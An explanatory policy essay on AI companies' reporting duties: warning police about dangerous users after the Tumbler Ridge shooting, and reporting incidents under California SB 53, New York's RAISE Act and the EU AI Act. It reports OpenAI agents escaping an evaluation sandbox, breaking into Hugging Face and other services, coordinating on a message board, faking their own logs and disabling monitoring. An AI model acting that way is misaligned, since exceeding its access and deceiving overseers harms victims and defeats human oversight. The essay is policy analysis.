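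The comparison with legal requirements is also a weak test, because reports can exceed what the law demands and still leave out what the public most needs. A company that publishes voluntarily can also stop whenever the findings become embarrassing, and the cases it does publish don't show what happened in the others. It could easily fix part of this by stating how many accounts it banned for each kind of misuse, how long they had typically been active, and how many victims it warned. Attackers would learn almost nothing useful from those numbers.

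## Must an AI company warn the police about a dangerous user?

An AI company usually doesn't have to warn the police about a dangerous user. Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a law journal at the University of Minnesota, finds that American and Canadian law allow a company to tell the authorities about a user who seems about to hurt somebody, but don't require it. Such a warning concerns one person and is useful only if it arrives in time, while the misuse reports that AI companies publish mostly describe groups whose accounts they have already closed.

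The question reached the courts after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months earlier and had not told the police.

### The ordinary rule and the Tarasoff exception

In common-law countries such as Britain, Canada and the United States, a private person or company seldom has a legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else. A bus passenger who overhears a threat may call the police but breaks no law by staying silent. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, in which one party has some control over the dangerous person, as a jailer has over a prisoner, or responsibility for the victim, as a school has for its pupils. They also make an exception for anyone who helped create the danger.

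The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he meant to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later the patient killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may require more than telling the police.

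California has since kept the duty narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found that a county had no duty to warn a whole neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened an unspecified child there. A later statute limits therapists' liability to cases where a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states vary, and some permit therapists to warn but don't require it.

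An AI company is like a therapist in that some people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. But the company has not examined the user and may not know the user's real name. It can't arrange treatment, and its main power is to close the account.

The Tarasoff rule fits some cybercrimes better than others. A gang that asks a chatbot for emails to steal wages at a particular clinic has identified its victim, but the theft is not a physical danger. If a user prepares to shut down a hospital's systems, the victim is identifiable and patients could die, so the argument for a duty to warn is much stronger.

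### A security firm that learns of a danger

Suppose the clinic hires a security firm to investigate the payroll theft, and the firm finds a list of the gang's next targets. The firm has a contract with the clinic but no relationship with the gang or the other targets, so it ordinarily has no duty to warn those targets. Data breach laws mostly put the duty to notify people on the organisation that held the data, not on the investigator it hired. The contract may also forbid the firm to share what it found.

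Confidentiality gives way when lives are at stake. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a psychiatrist hired by a defence lawyer to assess a client came to believe that the client would attack more women in Vancouver. Lawyer-client privilege covered the interview, and Canadian courts protect that privilege more strongly than almost any other kind of confidentiality. The Supreme Court of Canada still allowed disclosure because there was a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable group. A commercial confidentiality clause would be unlikely to prevent disclosure in such a case. The judgment permitted a warning but created no general duty to give one, and it concerned death and serious injury, not theft.

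For ordinary cybercrime, then, the contract usually matters most. A firm can avoid the problem by agreeing with each client at the start that it may warn other targets without naming the client. This would put little burden on the client, and it would let the firm phone the clinics on the list the same day.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

OpenAI confirmed the main facts on 26 February in a letter from its vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system flagged the shooter's account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

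OpenAI has said only that it considered alerting the Canadian authorities, but news organisations have reported more about the internal debate. According to *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada’s AI Regulation Failure* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026), about a dozen employees knew of the account and some argued for contacting the police.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old shooter killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) afterwards. After the police published the shooter's name, the company discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

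In her letter, O'Leary said OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers no longer expect a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. On 23 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

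The basic threshold has changed less than these announcements suggest. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In February the company had described the old standard in almost the same words, but it now accepts weaker evidence that the risk exists.

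O'Leary said the work on new criteria dated from "several months ago", so it probably began before the shooting. A company that loosens its criteria can apply them to accounts it has already banned. If OpenAI had done so by January, its reviewers might have looked at the June account again. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon said in March that OpenAI would re-examine old cases, but the company did not specifically confirm this.

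### The lawsuits

Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI and Altman in California, with 37 claims by September. British Columbia announced its own suit there on 21 September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's central allegation is that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and management overruled it. The province also alleges that a single phone call could have prevented the killings. No court has tested either claim.

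The two allegations need different evidence. OpenAI's emails and staff should show who recommended what. Whether a call would have prevented the shooting depends on how the police would have responded, eight months before the attack, to a warning about someone they already knew. Diab notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that officers had made several mental-health calls to the home and that doctors had hospitalised the shooter involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, and the lawful owner petitioned to get them back.

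OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. In an argument that became public on 7 December, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". That wording closely follows the California rule. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it also says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

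Besides claiming that OpenAI had a duty to warn, the families accuse it of aiding the shooter, which would make it more than a bystander. OpenAI replies that they quote the conversations selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures are a reasonable answer to the charge that ChatGPT helped her, but they help OpenAI less on the duty to warn, since so many refusals might suggest that the company had plenty of notice. A model can refuse a prompt for reasons unrelated to violence, though, and a court would need to know how many of the refusals reached a human reviewer.

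On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep the conversations sealed in their entirety. OpenAI had argued for secrecy partly on the basis of the Stored Communications Act, the US law that restricts what providers may disclose about customers' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Van Dort assumes that the Act does apply, and relies on its exception for emergencies involving death or serious injury. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, American companies have more freedom to warn the police than they have usually assumed, including about dangers that are serious but not immediate.

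If the cases move to Canada, or if Corley applies Canadian law, *Tarasoff* will matter less. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada described the situations in which someone may have to act to protect others. One is running a business that takes on responsibilities to the public, which is why a bar may be liable for a drunk customer who drives home. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI is like the bar, because it profits from the user, monitors what the user does and can refuse service. OpenAI could answer that a bartender can see that a customer is drunk, but its reviewers had to guess a user's intentions from text.

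### Has Canadian law changed?

AI companies do not yet have a duty to call the police about a dangerous user. A 2021 proposal would have required some online companies to report to the police, but the government dropped it after heavy criticism. A 2024 online-harms bill lapsed before the 2025 election.

The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), the bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and adopt crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. A protocol could consist of showing the user a helpline number, so the bill's effect on police referrals depends on details that regulators would settle later. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, and in September she also asked Ottawa to change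 the Criminal Code.

On 19 October, while C-34 was still before Parliament, the justice minister tabled the official analysis of its effects on constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved. A law requiring companies to give private conversations to the police would raise the same issue more sharply.

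### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning serious violence. The company has a very good automated test that flags 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. The test flags 90 plotters, but it also flags about 10,000 people who are writing thrillers, playing games or venting about their boss, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users is planning violence.

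The test wrongly flags only one in 10,000 innocent users, but there are about a million innocent users for every plotter. Even if the test caught all 100 plotters, the share of flagged users who are innocent would barely change.

Human review helps a great deal. Assume, generously, that reviewers clear 99% of the innocent users and correctly keep 80% of the plotters.

| | Plotters | Other users |
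|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the test | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Kept after human review | 72 | about 100 |

The police would now receive about 172 names, and two in five would be actual plotters. If each report takes an officer three hours to check, they would take roughly 500 hours in total, compared with 30,000 if the company forwarded every alert. However, the reviewers would wrongly clear 18 plotters whom the test had flagged.

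The 99% figure is probably optimistic, because reviewers read the same conversation as the automated test, and a convincing piece of fiction may fool both. Telling the novelist from the plotter would take other information that the company doesn't have, such as a recent police visit or a gun in the house.

### Arguments over a legal duty

The main argument for a legal duty is that companies now set their own thresholds for warning the police and face no legal penalty for choosing badly. Giansante points out in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that banks must report suspicious transactions and health professionals must report some dangerous patients. OpenAI's change of mind supports the argument, because OpenAI says it would now refer an account that it chose not to refer in 2025, and it could tighten its criteria again without asking anybody.

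Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, thinks the comparison with banks and doctors fails. Predicting violence from text is harder than spotting a suspicious payment, and an AI company sees only fragments of text, without a clinician's knowledge of the person's life. A company facing penalties for failing to report would report anything doubtful. In the example above, if a law fined the company for each plotter it missed but not for false alarms, its cheapest option would be to skip human review and forward all 10,090 names.

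Diab is right about the fragments, but that is also a reason to share them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police knew about the mental-health crises and the guns, while OpenAI knew about the conversations. A report might not have prevented the shooting, but the police, with their background knowledge, could have interpreted the conversations better than OpenAI's reviewers could.

False alarms can also hurt people. OpenAI has warned about police turning up to question users who have broken no law, and such visits can escalate. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, adds that the same duty could extend to email, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies carry almost everything people write. He would require companies to publish their standards for referral and the number of reports they make each year. Publishing these figures and standards is worthwhile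 whatever else governments decide, but annual totals would leave out the accounts a company debated and chose not to report, so an auditor would have to read a sample of those.

Users may also stop confiding in chatbots if they fear a police report, which Diab sees as a drawback because many people use chatbots to work through difficult feelings. Plotters may also hide their plans, and if half of the 100 in the example did so, the test would catch 45 plotters and still flag 10,000 innocent people. There is some evidence that determined users move elsewhere. The shooter opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI says that she later complained about the chatbot's safer answers, said she would use another company's model and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

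In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, says that requiring companies to report every suspicion is "just not workable" because the police lack the capacity and the reports would include harmless behaviour. She also expects that a legal minimum would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had, in which case it would not have produced a report in June 2025. But she thinks lawmakers should consider a narrow rule, and that the police should hear about a real concern for people's safety even when the danger isn't imminent.

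Van Dort proposes requiring companies to report credible threats of serious harm to a tipline, where specialists would decide which ones to pass on to the police. The proposal is modelled on the American system for child sexual abuse material, under which companies must report what they find to a national centre that forwards it to the police. The largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. Van Dort also cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to tell the authorities when they suspect a serious threat to life, although it is less clear how far that rule covers private conversations with a chatbot.

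An expert body would take the decision away from a company that worries about its reputation and legal costs. It would also build up experience across companies, which no single firm's reviewers can do. Diab objects that it would still be working from fragments of text. Its staff would have more information if they could check police records, but then a public agency would be combining people's private conversations with their official files. Safeguards, such as requiring two specialists to agree that the text is alarming before a check, could limit this intrusion but not remove it.

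The child-protection model has another weakness when applied to violence. It doesn't require companies to search for anything, so a company could escape most of its duty by monitoring less. Requiring companies to monitor would close that gap but create the surveillance that Geist fears.

The best reporting duty would probably be narrow. It would apply when a company's own reviewers, having read the conversation, seriously believe that a user may kill or badly injure somebody, whether or not the danger looks imminent. They would report to an expert body. The law would protect honest mistakes, whether in reporting a user or in not reporting one, but would punish a company that ignored its reviewers or stopped looking for dangerous users. If British Columbia's account of the debate inside OpenAI is true, this rule would have sent the June 2025 case to outside experts. If the reviewers were divided,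 as press reports suggest, the result would have depended on how many of them had to agree.

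## What must be reported when an AI model itself causes an incident?

An AI company whose own model causes harm seldom has to tell the public. In California it must tell a state office, but only about incidents close to a disaster. The European Union requires reports on a wider range of harm, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies have more reason to avoid these reports than to avoid warning the police about a dangerous user, because they are reporting on themselves and may face lawsuits over what they admit.

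### The laws in December 2026

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act: general-purpose models | EU AI Act: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | **Not yet in force**: starts 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | **Delayed** to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
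| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, if they offer models in New York | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Suppliers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit |
| What counts | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some deception by models | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | The same |
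| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives it | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National regulators |
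| Does the public see it? | No, only a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No, only a yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Not routinely | Not routinely |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million after that | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

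- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

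A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose a model escapes from a test and shuts down a clinic's computers for a week, costing the clinic $2 million. If nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the loss of control, because the damage was far below $1 billion. If one patient was injured, the developer would have 15 days to report it.

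A report need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can report through the same confidential portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027, so the public doesn't yet know how many reports there have been.

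Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also send the office a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state might learn of a near miss this way, but these summaries are also confidential. The maximum fine for failing to report amounts to no more than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now largely copies California's SB 53. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide from the law firm DWT, shows that the act defines a critical safety incident as SB 53 does, so the clinic's shutdown wouldn't count in New York either. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and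 Education (RAISE)* confirms that the reports are confidential, as in California.

New York sets a better starting point for the reporting deadline than California does. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident, so the deadline may never start for a company that doesn't investigate an alert. The text published by the New York State Senate allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. This makes it harder for a company to ignore strong evidence and then claim that it hadn't discovered anything.

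No federal law requires AI companies to report model incidents, and none overrides the state laws. DWT warns that this could change. An executive order from President Trump tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the White House has called for Congress to override state rules on AI development. Both state laws would also allow the states to let companies follow federal reporting rules instead, if those rules were at least as strict. So far, the White House has a self-regulatory safety framework, which companies were beginning to adopt in October, according to Duball (2026), in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

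California's SB 53 has already inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put the law into practice.

### Europe's wider net

The EU's AI Act covers much smaller harms than SB 53 does. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track and report "serious incidents", which include a single death or serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. The Act has no $1 billion threshold. If the runaway model had shut down a European clinic, the developer would probably have had to consider whether the loss counted as serious harm to property, and whether the clinic was critical infrastructure.

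The Act requires only that companies report without undue delay. Specific deadlines come from a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can dispute what counts as undue delay.

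The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems covers many more companies, including those that sell software to screen job applicants. The EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules that define those systems, so for now the duty applies to few systems.

### When each company knew about the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is the best available test of these laws because it involved a powerful model, a real victim and a company that didn't notice for weeks.

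| 2026 | What each party knew or disclosed |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular agent activity on its own systems |
| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and staff let the test continue |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face stops the break-in, reports it to the police and tells the public, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its models to Hugging Face |
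| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part |
| 28 July | OpenAI says its models also used accounts on four other services |
| 10 August | California's emergency office tells legislators that the incident was not reportable |
| Late August | Outside researchers publish a report on the models' behaviour |

Hugging Face, the victim, told law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens before OpenAI knew of its own role. By the time OpenAI went public, it had contacted Hugging Face, whose staff had already begun containing the damage, and notified the maker of a software product whose flaw the models had exploited. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it doesn't say which authorities or when.

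The owners of the other four services probably heard later. OpenAI's first statement and its updates, published as *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), do not mention the four accounts until 28 July, when they appear along with a few more that models had used in other tests. OpenAI said it would "continue to notify service owners directly", so it had presumably told some of them already.

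OpenAI published its first statement only one day after it made the connection, but the statement was incomplete. OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That may be true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then. OpenAI also didn't mention the alert of 27 June, which is the most embarrassing fact in the timeline and the most useful to other companies, because it shows how staff can misread a warning.

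According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem in late July, to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI's staff gave further details at a security conference in Las Vegas in August, according to a later Fortune report (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, then published the outside report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board, 700 had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their own activity logs.

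OpenAI deserves some credit for letting critics investigate, but it limited what they could examine. Mission Local reports that the researchers could study only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged seeing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had handled the incident. Their report is good evidence of what the models did, but these limits make it poor evidence of what OpenAI should have done.

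### Did any law require OpenAI to report it?

Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth category, deception by a model, is less clear-cut than Snow's answer suggests. SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive the company. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED reports when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local says something similar to KQED. Agents that fake their logs to avoid oversight seem to fit the law's words "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer".

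The state could still argue that the deception didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a court might agree. But METR and Redwood hadn't published their findings when Snow testified, and it isn't clear what his office had seen by then. A state is in a weak position if it depends on a company's account of an incident to decide whether the company must report it.

The deadlines would also have depended on what counted as discovery. If the break-in had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report to California would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after its public announcement. If the 27 June alert had counted as discovery, the report would have been due on 12 July, before Hugging Face told anyone. New York's law would have moved these deadlines to 23 July and 30 June, but it wasn't in force, and its definition of an incident would have raised the same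 doubts.

OpenAI's strongest obligation to report was probably in Europe. The code of practice it signed requires companies to report certain breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. OpenAI could reply that the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market. That would help with the unreleased prototype involved in the break-in, but less with GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, which it had already released. It could also dispute that Hugging Face suffered serious harm. Since the EU doesn't routinely publish these reports, outsiders may not learn whether OpenAI filed one.

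Hugging Face may also have had a duty to disclose the incident. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but in July it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken customers' data. The law was therefore more likely to require disclosure from the company that was hacked than from the company whose models did the hacking.

Mission Local says SB 53 didn't cover the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. Nor did it cover a case from May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. That case became public only when Reuters reported it. On 28 July OpenAI had said it knew of no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. That might well have been accurate, since a website is a smaller target. But because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could decide which incidents were too small to mention.

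### Making the rules stricter

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener was defending his own bill while running for Congress, but he has a good case. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model, acting without a user's request, increased the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody had been hurt. It would also have required yearly outside audits, which the company couldn't have limited to 18 days it chose itself.

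A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to collect a report on every security breach at an AI company. That limit is sensible, since the state doesn't need an AI safety report when a thief steals an AI company's laptops. But a rule could cover models that gain unauthorised access to somebody else's systems without covering ordinary thefts. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, raised a more basic problem at the August hearing when she said legislators couldn't tell whether any company was complying with SB 53.

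OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change may be sincere, but it also suits the company, because OpenAI has already borne the burdens of disclosure and a stricter law would impose them on its competitors too.

Prosecutors acted without waiting for a new law. By August a group of states had demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that led to the break-in until it could show the testing was safe, and Alabama had opened an investigation under its consumer-protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI promised to give the authorities its technical report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and soon served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over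 information.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling it a "public nuisance" and asking a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. These general laws can cover incidents that SB 53 misses, and a subpoena can force a company to hand over records it would rather keep to itself. But they work slowly, and usually only after an incident is famous.

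### What public databases can see

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents but have no legal power to demand them. The best known is the AI Incident Database, public since 2020. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news article. Editors decide whether it qualifies and group all reports of the same event under one number. The database holds more than 1,000 incidents, from self-driving car crashes to fraud with cloned voices. AIAAIC, a British project that began in 2019, also relies on people to collect and check cases, but it includes broader controversies, such as disputes over how a company gathered its training data.

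The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects incidents automatically. Since 2023 its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has used software to search news articles worldwide for AI harms or dangers and group the articles that seem to describe the same event. The software catches far more than volunteers could and updates quickly, but it can mistake commentary for an incident, or count one event twice when newspapers describe it differently. The AI Incident Database is a better source of well-documented examples, while the OECD's monitor is more useful for seeing what the press is covering this month.

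These collections all depend mostly on journalists. The Hugging Face break-in is easy for them to include because two companies announced it and reporters wrote about it for months. In early July they would have contained nothing about it, although OpenAI's monitoring tool had already flagged the activity. They would have missed the German website until Reuters found it. The payroll theft at the clinic might appear in a local paper as an ordinary fraud, with no mention of the chatbot that wrote the emails.

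For the same reason, the databases can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen every year and journalists report 5% of them, so the databases record 50. If interest in AI grows and journalists report 10% the next year, the databases would record 100, and a reader might conclude that incidents had doubled. Real incidents could also double while the recorded number stayed the same, if reporters lost interest in a common kind of fraud.

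Press reports also rarely explain why a model did what it did, a point Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan made about AI agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). An investigator needs the agent's activity log, the instructions it received, its written reasoning and details of the tools it could use. Companies seldom publish these, partly because they may contain users' private data. The researchers recommend that companies keep such records and give them to investigators on request. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood could count the agents that used the message board only because OpenAI gave them access to its records.

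Since 2024 MITRE, an American non-profit, has let organisations confidentially submit incidents involving their AI systems, and it shares anonymised versions with participants. This could capture cases that journalists never hear about, but only if companies choose to submit them, and the public doesn't see the reports.

### How aviation gets people to admit mistakes

Compulsory reports aren't always candid. If an admission leads to a fine, people will admit as little as the law allows, and may avoid finding out more. California's lawsuit gives AI companies a new reason for caution. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's publications against it, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a study a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably advise against publishing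 such a study.

Aviation faced this problem 50 years ago. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

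The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone, took it over. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics now send NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System about 100,000 reports a year.

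NASA protects people who report by removing names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its database, and by returning the part of the form that identifies them. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a mistake another way, it can still record the violation but will usually waive the fine or suspension, as long as the person reported the mistake within ten days, made it inadvertently, and hasn't broken the rules in the previous five years. A pilot who deliberately flies drunk gets no protection.

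NASA publishes much of what it learns. Anyone can search the anonymised reports, and a monthly newsletter describes instructive ones. When several crews describe the same confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the airport or the FAA. It can't tell from the reports how often such confusion happens, because the people who choose to report aren't a random sample of those who were confused.

Airlines report accidents to a different organisation, under different rules. They must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The NTSB can demand records and wreckage, and it publishes its conclusions about the cause, naming the airline. It can't fine anyone, and courts can't use its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though victims' families can still use the underlying facts.

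The two schemes can coexist because they rarely cover the same event. The NTSB investigates accidents to find out why they happened, while NASA collects confidential reports of dozens of smaller mistakes that could lead to the next one. Airlines could hide accidents if the confidential scheme accepted them, and pilots would stop reporting near misses if every one led to a full investigation.

### What would work for AI

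*Trust but Verify* says that California must still ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that how to sort the incoming reports is one of the main choices the state faces. The paper is a friendly assessment of SB 53, since several of its contributors worked on the policy that the law follows, and some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the emergency office. It still accepts that SB 53 should not be the final policy.

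*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned before it passed SB 53, recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. SB 53 provides for both, but members of the public can report only critical safety incidents, which few people outside an AI company could recognise. A hospital technician, for example, might notice that a model had behaved strangely but couldn't know whether it had deceived its developer.

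Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine reporting schemes from safety-critical industries. They list seven design choices for any scheme, including who receives the reports, whether near misses count, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report arrives. SB 53 is fairly conventional on most of these, but it largely leaves out near-miss reports, which are the main strength of the aviation scheme.

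Copying NASA's scheme directly would cause problems because only a handful of companies train the most powerful AI models. Thousands of crews land at American airports every day, so a report about a confusing approach doesn't reveal who wrote it. But if California's first summary describes an unnamed developer whose agents attacked another AI company, every reader will know which developer it was. The emergency office may respond by removing so much detail that nobody learns anything. It would be better for regulators to name the company in serious cases, as the NTSB does, and keep only the individual employees anonymous.

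Those employees also need a different kind of protection than pilots do. The government can promise not to take away a pilot's licence, but an engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear being fired. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff whose work involves assessing or handling critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company poses a catastrophic danger or has broken the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But someone who thought the 27 June alert deserved a closer look might not have believed either of those things. A confidential scheme for near misses would let that person describe what happened without accusing the company of anything.

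People who report to NASA also usually know what went wrong, because they were in the cockpit. An engineer may know that an agent disabled a monitor without knowing why, and the explanation may be in millions of lines of logs that only the company holds. A confidential scheme without access to those logs could explain few of the incidents reported to it. It would need an investigator with the NTSB's power to demand records, at least for the worst cases.

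A better law could therefore require a short report within 72 hours whenever a company has good reason to believe that one of its models gained unauthorised access to someone else's systems, whatever the damage, or defeated its monitoring outside a test of that behaviour. An independent body would investigate the serious cases and publish the results, and courts could bar its conclusions, but not the facts, from damages suits. Staff would report near misses confidentially to a separate body with no power to punish. Reporting would take little work, since a company that already knows about a break-in can describe it in a page.

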